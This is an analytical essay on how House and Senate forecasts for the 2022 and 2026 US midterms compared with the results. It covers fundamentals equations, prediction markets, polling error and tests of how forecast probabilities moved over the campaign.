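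With growth of 0.4%, approval of 39% and 218 seats, the equation gives a loss of about 45 seats. Masket's published forecast was 46, a difference that rounding in the coefficients could easily explain. Taken literally, the equation implies that approval would have had to be about 75% for Republicans to lose no more than two seats, so on this evidence the House was far from a toss-up.

The third model comes from Charles Tien and Michael Lewis-Beck, who have used versions of it since 2010. In *Political Economy Forecasts*, Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026) treat the midterm as a referendum on the president's party. They start with presidential approval, income growth and how long the president has been in office, then adjust for local conditions, candidate quality and time in office. According to the Center for Political Studies, a simpler version with net approval and six months of income change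 gives good estimates with August figures.

Other models leave out opinion polls. *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* (Whiteley, 2026) uses the economy and seat totals since the Civil War. *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share* (Fair, 2026) starts from the theory that swing voters judge only the party in power and ignore what the other party did when it last governed. Fair's original work on presidential elections used inflation and growth in GDP per person as its economic measures.

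*Forecasting a Democratic Resurgence?* (Algara, Hale and colleagues, 2026) combines presidential approval and the generic ballot with the partisanship of the median seat at stake. A Brookings commentary of 8 September 2026 weighed the generic ballot, the president's approval and the new district maps rather than combining them in one equation, and forecast a Democratic gain of 25 to 30 seats.

The table compares these House forecasts with the results. It also includes the 2014 forecast by Bafumi and colleagues discussed in the earlier section on polls.

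| Midterm | Forecast | Date or basis | Forecast loss for the president's party | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Abramowitz's equation | Fitted afterwards | 47 | 30 |
| 2014 | Bafumi and colleagues | Polls five and six months before | 14 | 13 |
| 2022 | Abramowitz | Published before the vote | 18 | 9 |
| 2026 | Abramowitz, with Democrats 1.5 points ahead | April 2025 | 17 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Lewis-Beck and Tien | October 2025 | 28 | 45–47 |
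| 2026 | The same model, updated | February 2026 | 49 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Masket | May 2026 | 46 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Brookings | September 2026 | 25–30 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Tien and Lewis-Beck | Special issue, October 2026 | 17–33 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Algara and colleagues | Special issue, October 2026 | 24 | 45–47 |
| 2026 | Whiteley | Special issue, October 2026 | 22 | 45–47 |

On 15 October, Political Science Now's *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) announced the special issue, a collection of 17 articles in the journal PS: Political Science & Politics. Some of the forecasts in the issue became public in October but used data from months earlier.

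The 2026 forecasts didn't improve steadily as the election approached. Lewis-Beck and Tien's model forecast 28 seats 13 months before the vote, which was about 18 too low, and 49 seats in February, nine months before, which was about 3 too high. Their final range was at least 12 seats too low. The jump from 28 to 49 followed a fall in Donald Trump's approval over the winter. The final version also had different inputs, so the changes don't show the effect of lead time alone. A reader who saw only the February forecast would have thought the model much better than one who saw only the final range.

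Abramowitz's equation was fitted to 20 elections, so its accuracy on those elections should be judged separately from its forecasts. Its fitted values were within 10 seats of the result in 16 of the 20. The largest miss was in 1994, when Democrats lost 22 more seats than the equation implies. Its 2022 forecast missed by nine seats, which was still better than most. RealClearPolitics expected Democrats to lose about 30 seats, and some political scientists expected an even larger loss. For 2026, the equation gives a Republican loss of about 29 seats with the 6-point Democratic lead of May and about 36 with the 8.8-point lead of election day.

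### Redistricting and an equation that can't see it

In May 2026, Abramowitz tried to allow for the new district maps by starting Republicans with 10 more seats than they held. Democrats were still favoured unless they lost their lead of about six points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Are Still Favored to Take the House* (2026).

This adjustment makes the maps look less useful to Republicans than they might have been. In the equation, each extra seat adds 0.54 to the expected losses, so ten seats from redistricting add only 4.6 to the expected Republican total. But a seat that a legislature drew to favour a party isn't vulnerable for the same reason as one the party won in a landslide.

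With a tied generic ballot, Abramowitz's method leaves Republicans with about 212 seats. Adding all 10 seats to the original forecast gives them 217, one short of a majority and essentially a toss-up. The new map in Texas didn't bring Republicans the seats they wanted, which suggests that the right number was between the two. With Democrats six points ahead, they were favoured under either method.

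### Why Masket's hit proves little

Political Wire's *Economic Fundamentals Point to Big Blue Wave* (2026) quoted Masket's forecast of 46 seats on 12 May, almost six months before the election. Democrats gained 45 to 47. This might suggest that a short equation in May beat a well-informed analyst in September.

Coming this close to the result takes some luck. Algara and colleagues forecast 196 seats for Republicans, with a 95% interval from 160 to 221, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 seats. If Masket's equation has a similar error, it would land within one seat of the result only about 8% of the time, even if the equation were right.

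With the same standard deviation, a loss of 46 seats is about twice as likely if the correct expected loss was 46 as it is if the correct figure was 27 or 28, the middle of the Brookings range. A reader who had no preference between the two forecasts beforehand should now favour Masket's by about 2 to 1. This is some evidence for Masket's forecast, but well short of the 20 to 1 used earlier as a standard of proof.

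Even 2 to 1 is generous, because people noticed Masket's forecast after it came true. The forecasts in the table for 2026 run from 17 to 49 seats, and with that many spread so widely, at least one was likely to be close. Masket acknowledged that his forecast was an outlier, calling it "wildly out of line with other predictions" and saying he would be surprised if it was right.

The forecast also ignored redistricting. In the same article, smotus cited Morris's estimate that the new maps were worth about six seats to Republicans. Subtracting those seats would have lowered the forecast to 40 and made it less accurate, so something else in the equation must have been too favourable to Republicans by about the same amount.

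A similar equation would have done badly in 2022. Americans lost more purchasing power before that midterm than before any other in Masket's data, yet Democrats lost only nine seats. Masket called 2022 "a huge outlier" and noted that the line relating income growth to seats would be much steeper without it. That one election therefore strongly affects the weight given to the economy, and nobody can be sure whether 2022 or 2026 is the better guide to the next midterm.

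The Brookings commentary discounted historical evidence for a larger gain. Earlier this century, opposition parties with a similar late-summer lead had gained between 31 and 63 seats. The commentary judged a landslide that big "probably out of reach" because so few districts were still evenly balanced. This argument was sensible but turned out to be wrong. The commentary's forecast was still closer than that of what it called the smart money, which expected a gain of about 17 seats.

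### Right about control, wrong about the size

All 12 House forecasts in the special issue had Democrats winning, according to Political Science Now. Whiteley forecast 237 Democratic seats and the party won at least 260, but both numbers are well above the 218 needed for a majority. Republicans had only two seats to spare, so even a small loss would have ended their majority, which made control much easier to forecast than the number of seats. Because the models used similar evidence, their agreement shouldn't be counted as 12 independent confirmations.

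The Senate was harder to forecast. Political Science Now's *Introduction to Forecasting the 2026 US Midterm Elections Special Issue at PS* (2026) describes the forecasts for the chamber as "split". Whiteley predicted 47 seats for Democrats. Tien and Lewis-Beck predicted that Republicans would lose six or seven seats, enough to lose control. Algara and colleagues expected Republicans to keep 51 seats and gave them a 55% chance of control, although other versions of their model produced a Democratic majority. Republicans lost nine seats and ended with 44.

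Abramowitz's Senate equation came closest, although Abramowitz had advised readers not to trust it. In April 2025 it predicted that Republicans would lose about five seats if the generic ballot was tied, plus 0.36 of a seat for each point of Democratic lead. With the 8.8-point lead Democrats had on election day, the predicted loss is about eight seats. Abramowitz doubted the equation because nearly all the Republican seats were in states Trump had carried, so Democrats would probably need a lead of close to 10 points for Republicans to lose four. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, so the result supports the equation but doesn't refute Abramowitz's objection.

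In *ElectIt*, Ebanks, Katz and King warn against betting on or evaluating point estimates without their uncertainty. By that standard, the forecasts by Algara and colleagues look better than the table suggests. They overestimated Republican seats by at least 21 in the House and by seven in the Senate, but both results fell inside the published intervals. Both errors were in the same direction, as one would expect from shared error, so together they provide little more evidence about the model than one miss would.

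### Errors that a regression leaves out

Seat models often look more certain than they should because their error is usually measured by how far past results lie from the fitted equation. That measure leaves out the uncertainty in the coefficients, which is considerable when a researcher estimates four of them from about 20 midterms. It also doesn't account for the fact that researchers can try many combinations of predictors and keep the one that fits best. And it applies to 2026 only if voters respond to income and approval as voters did in 1950.

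A model's errors are normally smaller for the elections used to fit it than in real forecasts, and comparing two models gives a rough idea of the difference. In Abramowitz's equation, 16 of 20 fitted values are within 10 seats of the actual result, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 seats. Algara and colleagues tested their model by making 34 forecasts for each chamber, each using only information from before the election, and their published range implies a standard deviation twice as large. The comparison is not a clean one because the models and samples also differ.

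The size of the forecast error matters most when the expected result is close to the number of seats needed for a majority. Abramowitz forecast that Republicans would lose 13 seats if the generic ballot was tied. If the error has a standard deviation of 8 seats, that forecast gives Democrats about a 90% chance of winning the House. If the standard deviation is 16 seats, the chance is about 75%. A model that understates its error can therefore be right about which party is favoured but overstate that party's chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

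Accuracy figures for individual seats can also mislead. In *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections*, Enns, Farah and colleagues (2026) used data from 100 days or more before past elections and called 96% of seats correctly since 1996. If 385 of the 435 seats are safe, as in the earlier example, someone who tosses a coin for the other 50 will get about 94% of all seats right. Reaching 96% takes about 33 correct calls in those 50, which is useful but much less striking. Enns and colleagues sensibly checked the seats that experts had called toss-ups, and found that chance couldn't explain their model's success there.

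Their 96% figure comes from tests on past elections. The 2026 forecast was made before the result was known, and with 100 days to go it gave Democrats a 9-in-10 chance of winning the House.

### Control forecasts in 2014 and 2018

Real forecasts of chamber control from before 2022 also show how much the choice of model mattered. Before the 2014 midterm, the three Senate models from the first section gave Republicans chances of 77%, 43% and about 50%. Republicans won the Senate, so the models' Brier scores were about 0.05, 0.32 and 0.25. An average of the three forecasts would have scored 0.19, better than two of the models. That is a reasonable result to hope for when a reader can't tell which model is best.

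Erikson's published forecast of the 2018 House vote was off by less than a point, but a reader who combined it with uniform swing would have rated Democrats clear underdogs to win the House, which they won. FiftyPlusOne's estimate for July 2018 correctly favored Democrats, at 76%, but it comes from a backtest done eight years later.

### Prediction markets far from election day

Markets should have an advantage months ahead, because traders can consider things that polls can't yet measure. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa with a $500 limit on each person's investment, have provided a test of this since 1988. A vote-share contract on a candidate who gets 44% of the vote pays 44 cents. A winner-take-all contract pays a dollar if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so only its price can be read as a probability of winning.

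Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz, who helped to run the markets, found that vote-share prices had half the error of polls taken at the same time. The price was closer to the result than the latest poll on three days out of four. Erikson and Wlezien confirmed these figures but thought the comparison was unfair, because a price forecasts the result while a poll measures opinion on the day. After they corrected the polls for the usual shrinkage of early leads, the weekly poll projection was closer to the result than the market price on 63% of days. The market had done well mainly because traders made the same correction.

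The winner-take-all markets did worse. In the four campaigns from 1992 to 2004, probabilities based on the corrected polls were closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. More than 90 days before the election, the price stayed near 50% however one-sided the polls were. Traders apparently allowed for far more change during the campaign than past polls justified.

This result matters to anyone who checks a betting site in June, because a price near 50% could mean only that November is a long way off. But the evidence is weaker than the 87% figure suggests, because all those days come from four elections, and Erikson and Wlezien scored the probabilities by absolute error, which gives exaggerated probabilities better scores when favourites win.

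Counting each campaign once better shows how strong the evidence is. Averaged over each of the four campaigns, the market gave the eventual winner of the popular vote chances of 62%, 71%, 50% and 55%, while the poll-based method gave 78%, 92%, 57% and 69%. Dividing the poll-based figure by the market figure for each campaign and multiplying the four ratios favours the poll-based method by about 2.3 to 1. However, the market prices were forecasts made at the time, while the researchers calculated the poll-based ones afterwards.

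There are two other reasons to expect prices to lean towards 50% months before an election. Erikson and Wlezien mention the underdog bias seen in horse racing, where bettors pay too much for long shots. Traders also have to tie up their money until the election. Buying a 90-cent contract on a favourite ties up 90 cents, while taking the other side ties up only 10, so the favourite's backer needs a larger reward for waiting.

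A simple version of this can be worked out exactly. Suppose both traders want a return of r by election day, and that their estimates lie equally far above and below the true chance, q. The price at which both are willing to trade is

price = (q + r ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + r).

If q is 90% and both want a 2% return, the price is about 89 cents. If they want 20%, it is about 83 cents. A contract on an even contest stays at 50 cents in either case. Ordinary interest rates therefore explain only a small part of why prices in Iowa hardly responded to the polls.

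### Prices as an addition to the polls

A market price that is a poor forecast by itself can still improve a forecast based on polls. Erikson and Wlezien found that in presidential elections from 1936 to 2008, prices on the eve of the vote added nothing to the final polls. But markets should add least at the end of a presidential campaign, when polls are plentiful. Erikson and Wlezien acknowledge that David Rothschild's study of state contests in 2008 supported the markets, after he corrected the prices for underdog bias. The corrected prices had their biggest advantage early in the campaign and in uncertain races.

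Vaughan Williams and Reade (2015) compared polls, markets, experts and a statistical model over many US elections. The markets gave the most precise forecasts, with about as much bias as the corrected polls. Market forecasts tended to improve as the election approached, which fits the evidence that prices are least reliable long before an election.

The best recent test is Rossbach's *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?* (2026), which looked at the same Senate and governors' races from 2022 and 2024 several times. Rossbach averaged market prices with the probabilities from a model based on polls and fundamentals.

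| Time before the election | Change in the model's Brier score, 2022 | Change in the model's Brier score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28% lower | 28% lower |
| 30 days | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| 1 day | Higher | Little difference |

The early improvement was larger in competitive races and in races with few polls. This helps reconcile Rossbach's result with the presidential studies. A Senate race in summer may have only a handful of polls, so traders who know something about the candidates can add a lot of information. By the last day, the polls contain most of what the traders know.

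The traders' knowledge might not explain all of the improvement, though. Suppose a model gives a candidate 90% when the true chance is 75%. Averaging it with a price of 60% corrects the mistake, but so would moving the model three-eighths of the way towards 50% without using a market price. If summer models are overconfident and summer prices lean towards 50%, averaging the two will help even when the prices contain no information. Rossbach found the same pattern under different assumptions about polling error, which counts against this explanation, but it is hard to rule out with only two election years.

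In a post on *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the study of 2024 markets and models discussed earlier, Gelman suggested that a bettor might start from the market odds and use changes in a published forecast to decide how far to adjust them after new polls. Market odds can reflect unusual information that a model doesn't include, while a model is better for estimating what a new poll in one state implies for the others. This is good advice in October, but in June the market odds may be too close to 50%.

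Market prices can also move too slowly. *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control* (Gruca and Rietz, 2026) compared the Iowa markets with Kalshi, a much larger exchange. Daily price changes in Iowa showed no significant tendency to continue or reverse, as the martingale rule requires. Kalshi's prices sometimes had momentum, meaning that a rise was more likely to be followed by another rise. Gruca and Rietz suggest that Kalshi's size attracts hedgers, speculators and people who trade on trends, whereas the $500 limit keeps them out of the Iowa markets. Neither exchange consistently moved before the other, so a reader couldn't use one to predict the other.

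Suppose that in early June a well-tested model gives the opposition a 71% chance of winning the House, as in the running example, and a market gives it 50%. Their average is about 60%, the top of the range that Kent called "chances about even". But national polls are plentiful even in June, so the market adds less information than it does in a thinly polled Senate race, and its price is probably biased towards 50%. The best estimate is therefore likely to be between 60% and 71%, which makes the opposition a modest favourite.

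## Two campaigns followed from early summer to the result: 2022 and 2026

In June of both 2022 and 2026, forecasters had a clear favourite for the House and thought the Senate was fairly close to even. Both times, the June favourite won the House and the slight June underdog won the Senate.

### 2022: a Senate forecast that rose to 71% and fell back

In June 2022, FiveThirtyEight's initial forecast gave Republicans, then the opposition, an 86% chance of winning the House and a 60% chance of winning the Senate, according to Fleisher's *The pick-your-own-narrative election* (2022). By 4 October, their House chance had fallen to 69%, and Democrats had a 67% chance of keeping the Senate. The table adds the other dates from the first section and the final Senate forecast.

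| Date in 2022 | Democrats' chance of keeping the Senate | Republicans' chance of winning the House |
|---|---|---|
| June | 40% | 86% |
| September | 71% | – |
| 4 October | 67% | 69% |
| 21 October | 58% | – |
| 1 November | 50% | – |
| Final forecast | about 41% | – |
| Result | Kept, 51 seats to 49 | Won, 222 seats to 213 |

The Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade on 24 June, the biggest news of the summer, and Democrats' chances improved for the next three months. By early October the news was mixed. Fleisher listed damaging reports about the Republican Senate candidates in Georgia and Pennsylvania, but also Republican gains in several Senate polls and voters' worries about inflation. On 4 October, Politico changed its ratings of 23 House races, moving 12 towards Republicans and 11 towards Democrats. Democrats' chances in the Senate forecast then fell for five weeks as new polls favoured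 Republicans.

Modest changes in the vote are enough to produce these swings. In the running example, the standard deviation is 5 points in June, about 3.8 in mid-September and 3 on the eve of the election. With those values, a 40% chance in June means that Democrats were about 1.3 points short of what they needed in the decisive races. A 71% chance in mid-September puts them 2.1 points above it, and a 41% chance on the eve of the election puts them 0.7 points short. A gain of 3.4 points followed by a loss of 2.8 would therefore produce the whole path.

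The House forecast became less certain as the election approached. Fleisher contrasted this with 2018 and 2020, when FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts only became more certain. A rise in uncertainty is consistent with the martingale rule, under which uncertainty falls on average but will rise in some campaigns.

On 4 October the model gave Republicans a 32% chance of winning both chambers and Democrats a 30% chance. The most likely outcome, at 37%, was a Democratic Senate and a Republican House, which is what happened. If the two chambers had been independent, the chance of a Democratic sweep would have been only 21%. The model's figure was higher because the forecasts for the two chambers share errors.

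The national polls were very accurate that year. RealClearPolitics' final average had Republicans ahead by 2.5 points, and they won the House vote by 2.8 (Stanton 2026, *Who will win the midterms?*). Democrats still gained a Senate seat. As Fleisher had suggested, individual Senate races departed from the national trend.

FiveThirtyEight's final Senate forecast scored hardly better than its first, despite five more months of polls, fundraising reports and news. The Brier score was 0.36 for the June forecast, 0.08 for September's and 0.35 for the final one. This ranking depends on a single outcome. If Republicans had won two more close states, they would have taken the chamber and the September forecast would have scored worst.

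### The 2026 House: agreement on the favourite, from 62% to 98%

The Economist published its 2026 forecast on 29 April, more than six months before the vote. *Our prediction model for America's midterm elections* (Segger, 2026) gave Democrats a 19 in 20 chance of winning the House. In the same newsletter, Dan Rosenheck, the magazine's data editor, put the figure at 97.9%.

Rosenheck gave three main reasons. Democrats led by about 53% to 47% among voters who had made up their minds. In midterm campaigns since 1994, support for the president's party in the generic ballot had changed by an average of only 1.7 points over the last 190 days, with an average net shift of 1.3 points towards the opposition. And the district maps then in force were almost perfectly fair nationwide, so whichever party won more votes would probably win more seats.

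The model's estimates at that stage had missed past midterm votes by an average of 1.4 points of vote share. If the errors follow a normal curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points in the lead. Adding the average shift turns a 6-point lead into an expected win by 8.6 points. With a fair map, the formula from the earlier section on polls gives Φ(8.6 ÷ 3.5), or about 99%. With a required margin of 4 points, as other forecasters estimated by August, it gives Φ(4.6 ÷ 3.5), or about 91%. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the real model simulates every seat, but the difference between the two results shows how much of the confidence depended on the map.

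A ruling then overturned the new districts that Virginia had just adopted, which favoured Democrats. By 17 May The Economist put the Democrats' chance of winning at 90%, and the Republicans' chance had roughly doubled from about 5%, according to *A Very Sound Midterm Forecast* (benjamingrayzel). In August, *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast* (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026) noted that redistricting was helping Republicans in the South.

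Rosenheck had written that the assumption of fixed maps would probably fail because of new Republican gerrymanders, and that he was not rushing to bet on Democrats for that reason. The 97.9% forecast therefore applied only if the maps stayed the same. A forecaster who expects the maps to get worse for a party also expects to lower its chances later, and the martingale rule requires lowering them at once.

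Suppose that in April there was a 40% chance that the Virginia map would fall, leaving Democrats at 90%, and a 60% chance that it would survive, leaving them at 95%. The right April forecast would then have been 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 95, or 93%. The correction is small because Democrats were so far ahead. In a House race near 50%, a pending ruling on a few districts would matter much more.

The election-analysis site Split Ticket did allow for redistricting in its model, which is built by Lakshya Jain. On 17 June Jain gave Democrats an 86% chance "even after all of the mid-decade redistricting takes place", with a median of 229 seats. The model forecast that the new Texas map would gain Republicans two seats instead of the five they had planned, and even two proved too high. Rakich explains that the model is also unusual in using detailed responses from Split Ticket's own national polls to estimate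 how particular groups of voters have shifted.

Decision Desk HQ (2026), a company best known for reporting election results, was the outlier. On 15 July it gave Democrats only a 62% chance of winning the House. Less than three weeks later, FiftyPlusOne's first forecast gave them an 85% chance.

The polling average can account for most of that gap. Decision Desk HQ had Democrats ahead by 4 points, while FiftyPlusOne had them ahead by about 6 and forecast a 7-point win. If that forecast win were 5 points and the rest of FiftyPlusOne's forecast stayed the same, the chance of a Democratic majority would fall from 85% to about 66%. Rakich notes that Decision Desk HQ includes nearly every public poll and doesn't adjust for a pollster's quality or its usual lean towards one party, so its average could easily differ from the others by a point or two.

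Decision Desk HQ's figure of 227 Democratic seats, only three fewer than FiftyPlusOne's median, is harder to reconcile with the 62% chance it gave Democrats of winning the House. If 227 was the middle of its range, that probability implies a standard deviation of about 31 seats, compared with about 12 for FiftyPlusOne. That is so wide that 227 is more likely to be a count of the seats where Democrats were ahead. The model also included prices from Kalshi and Polymarket, which should have raised its probability if they affected it at all, because both markets put Democrats' chances in the House well above 62%.

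| Forecaster | Democrats' chance of winning the House, early figure | Final figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 95–98% (29 April), 90% (17 May) | 93% |
| Kalshi | 86% (29 April) | 94% |
| Polymarket | 78% (17 May) | 94.5% |
| Split Ticket | 86% (17 June) | 92% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 62% (15 July) | 84% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 85% (3 August) | 98% |

The final figures come from Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, which also reported 96% for Silver Bulletin and 89% for VoteHub, another forecasting site. The early figures differ in date as well as method, so the table isn't a fair comparison of the forecasters. But none of them called the House a toss-up at any stage, and the lowest figure, 62%, is outside even Kent's generous band for "chances about even".

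### The 2026 Senate: the same polls, 50% and 82%

Forecasters' estimates for the Senate began close together but later diverged widely. The Economist rated control of the chamber near even in April and gave Democrats a 49% chance of winning it in mid-May. Miami Herald's *Republican and Democrat Chances of Winning Every Senate Race Across US* (2026) reports that The Economist gave them 48% in June, with a median result of 50 seats for each party, which would have left Vice-President JD Vance to break ties.

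| Forecaster | Democrats' chance of winning the Senate, early figure | Final figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 48% (June) | about 52% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 43% (15 July) | 65% |
| FiftyPlusOne | 55% (3 August) | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 57% (24 August) | 82% |

Morris describes The Economist's final forecast as a coin flip. The 52% figure is inferred from the worst Senate score in the same post, 0.23. *Final Polls Reveal Democrats' Chances of Flipping the Senate* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that VoteHub was at 68% on election eve, when the prediction markets were at about 76%.

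The rise in Silver Bulletin's forecast reflects a real change in the polls. On 24 August it gave Democrats a 56.8% chance of Senate control and rated Texas the state most likely to decide the majority, according to Newsweek's *Nate Silver Outlines Which Races Could Decide Control of Senate* (2026). By 16 October the chance was 74.6%. If the standard deviation in the decisive states was about 4 points in August and 3 on the eve of the election, the forecast implies that the Democrats' advantage there grew from about 0.7 points to 2.7. The passage of time alone would have raised 57% only to about 59%. The generic ballot moved towards Democrats by a similar amount between August and November.

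The Economist presumably saw the same polls, so why didn't its forecast rise? The magazine's explanation of its model in April doesn't settle the question, but the Texas race shows how two careful models can disagree. In August, according to FiftyPlusOne, the state's usual partisanship and the national mood together pointed to a 6-point win for Ken Paxton, the Republican. The polls had James Talarico, the Democrat, ahead by 3. A model that gives the polls a weight of w expects a Democratic lead of

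3w − 6(1 − w) = 9w − 6,

which is positive only if w is more than two-thirds. At a weight of 80%, Talarico leads by 1.2 points, and at 50% Paxton leads by 1.5. The polls told a similar story in Alaska, Ohio and Iowa, where Democrats were running seven to nine points ahead of their states' partisan baseline. A forecaster who was a little more sceptical of polls in Republican states would therefore have marked down the Democrats in all the decisive races at once.

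In June The Economist had Paxton ahead by about 3 points, between the two estimates that FiftyPlusOne described in August. Segger had also stressed that all but two of the Democrats' potential targets were in states that Trump won by double digits. Both facts suggest that the model gave heavy weight to state partisanship, though they don't show how it weighted the final polls.

benjamingrayzel made a similar criticism in May, arguing that The Economist gave too little weight to candidates who had beaten their state's partisanship before. The three examples were Susan Collins, the Republican senator for Maine, Mary Peltola, the Democrat in Alaska, and Dan Osborn, an independent in Nebraska. Only Peltola won. Strong past performances are real evidence, but a candidate who has done unusually well once will often do less well the next time.

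A more fundamental problem is that there are too few past elections to settle the dispute. Rametta and Hare (2026), in *How Model Choice Obscures Forecast Uncertainty*, built 120 plausible Senate models that differed in the size of the incumbency advantage, the weight on a state's partisan lean and how strongly national conditions move individual races. Of these, 117 predicted the elections from 2010 to 2024 about equally well, but their estimates of Democrats' chance of winning control in 2026 ranged from 43.2% to 57.6%. Hundreds of Senate races help to estimate what matters within a race, but those elections provided only eight national environments for estimating how far all the races move together.

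Rametta and Hare recommend publishing this range beside the usual forecast, which seems right for a chamber near 50%. Their main model gave Democrats a 50.6% chance, and a reader who saw only that number might think the forecast was precise to a tenth of a point. The range covers only 14 points, less than half the gap between The Economist and Silver Bulletin in November. Some of that gap must come from choices Rametta and Hare didn't vary, probably including how far to trust late polls.

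Silver Bulletin's 82% also depended on modest leads. In *The 3-Point Problem in Nate Silver's 16 October Senate Midterms Forecast*, Whaley (2026) pointed out that a 3-point shift towards Republicans would have left Democrats with 50 seats, one short of control. On election day, Morris said of FiftyPlusOne's forecast that Democrats would end with 50 seats if the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, and 54 if they missed as in 2018 and 2022, according to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026).

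An 82% or 79% forecast already takes that warning into account. Polls had underestimated Republicans by about 3 points in 2020 and 2024, so forecasters had to allow for another miss of that size. Someone who thought a repeat was as likely as not could reasonably have called the Senate a toss-up. *8 Senate Races the Forecasters Can't Agree On* (Arrieta-Kenna, 2026) found that ten forecasters still disagreed about eight individual Senate races on the morning of the election.

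### The result, and a miss of more than five points

Democrats won at least 260 House seats and finished with 56 in the Senate, counting two independents. They gained nine Senate seats, including Mississippi and South Carolina, where hardly anyone in the spring had expected a close race. The Senate total was at the top of Rametta and Hare's 90% interval of 45 to 56 seats.

The final generic-ballot averages had Democrats ahead by 8.8 or 8.9 points. By early December their lead in the House vote was 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). The polls therefore pointed to the right party winning control but understated its margin by more than 5 points. Pew Research, quoted in Political Wire's *A First Look at How the Polls Did* (2026), found that they also understated Democrats in many of the major statewide races, particularly in Georgia and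 Texas.

Not all of the 5 points is polling error, because the generic ballot and the House vote measure slightly different things. Some voters have no candidate from one of the parties in their district but can still name that party to a pollster. Suppose 250,000 people vote in a safe Democratic district where a Republican would have won a quarter of them. If no Republican runs and those voters leave the line blank, the Democrats' national lead grows by 62,500 votes, or about 0.05 points. Adding one point would take 20 more districts without a Republican than without a Democrat, and adding all 5 would take about 100 more.

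Undecided voters explain a little more of the miss. If 8% of the people in the polls had no preference, an 8.8-point lead among everyone was a 9.6-point lead among those with a preference. Allowing a point each for uncontested seats and undecided voters still leaves a miss of 3 to 4 points.

Pew's account includes a clue about the cause. Democrats were keener to vote than Republicans and also more likely to answer surveys. Many pollsters now weight their samples by past vote to avoid overrepresenting the more eager party. This usually helps, as the 2012 polls showed. But in 2026 some of the Republicans who didn't answer may also have stayed home, in which case the weighting would have removed part of the Democrats' real advantage. Nobody has yet established that this happened.

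FiftyPlusOne's August forecast underestimated the winning margin by 7.2 points but was almost exactly right about how votes would turn into seats. It predicted a 7-point win and 230 seats, and its figures implied between three and four more seats for each extra point. At the actual margin, that rate gives about 257 seats, very close to the number won. The new maps protected Republicans about as much as the model predicted, but not enough to withstand the national swing.

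If the final polls, which had Democrats ahead by 8.8 points, had been wrong by the same 5.4 points in the other direction, Democrats would have won the House vote by 3.4 points, slightly less than the 4 that Fisher reported they needed for half the seats. The House would have been a toss-up on election night, and Democrats would almost certainly have lost the Senate.

The size of the polling error bears on how confident forecasters should have been. Morris gave Democrats a 99-in-100 chance of winning the House. Republicans needed a large polling error to win, and Morris explained that "there has never been a House polling miss this large". An error about that large then occurred, but in the Democrats' favour. With an expected lead of 8.8 points and a required margin of 4, a 98% chance implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. An error of 5.4 points or more in either direction should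 then occur about one time in 50. If the standard deviation was 3 points, such an error should occur about one time in 14, and the Democrats' chance was about 95%, which matches the markets' estimate.

The forecaster with the best House score may have been a little too confident. The evidence for this is weaker if uncontested seats and undecided voters explain part of the miss, and FiftyPlusOne's model used much more than the generic ballot.

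### What the movement of these forecasts can prove

In the movement test, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at p, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For FiveThirtyEight's 2022 Senate forecast, taking June, the September peak, the final figure and the result, the movement was

0.31² + 0.30² + 0.59² ≈ 0.53,

against an expected 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The table applies the same calculation to the other forecasts.

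| Forecast | Probabilities for the eventual winner | Movement | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, Senate 2022 | 40%, 71%, 41% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| FiveThirtyEight, House 2022 | 86%, 69% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| The Economist, Senate 2026 | 48%, 52% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Decision Desk HQ, Senate 2026 | 43%, 65% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| FiftyPlusOne, Senate 2026 | 55%, 79% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Silver Bulletin, Senate 2026 | 57%, 75%, 82% | 0.07 | 0.25 |
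| Decision Desk HQ, House 2026 | 62%, 84% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| FiftyPlusOne, House 2026 | 85%, 98% | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Almost two-thirds of the 0.53 total movement in FiveThirtyEight's 2022 forecast came on election night, when it jumped from 41% to certainty. If Republicans had won the Senate, the same series of forecasts would have had a total movement of 0.35. The totals therefore don't show that FiveThirtyEight overreacted in 2022 or that the 2026 forecasters reacted too slowly.

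The choice of dates also inflates the 2022 figure. The expected value of 0.24 applies to dates chosen in advance, and nobody could have known in June that September would be the peak. With 4 October and 1 November instead, the forecasts are 40%, 67% and 50%, and the movement is 0.35. Because movement can't be negative, its average limits how often it can be large. For a coherent forecaster who starts at 40%, movement could be 0.53 or more up to 45% of the time (0.24 ÷ 0.53). The true frequency may be much lower, but this test doesn't show that the path is suspicious.

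Low movement in a forecast is just as inconclusive. A coherent forecaster might say 55% in August, knowing that the final forecast will be either 79% or 31%, with equal chances. The campaign can then end in four ways.

| Final forecast | Result | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | Win | 39.5% | 0.10 |
| 79% | Loss | 10.5% | 0.68 |
| 31% | Win | 15.5% | 0.53 |
| 31% | Loss | 34.5% | 0.15 |

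The average is 0.25, as the rule requires, but no single campaign produces that value. FiftyPlusOne's Senate path is the one in the first row, which is the most common. The same forecaster, using the same coherent method, would sometimes produce a path with as much movement as FiveThirtyEight's.

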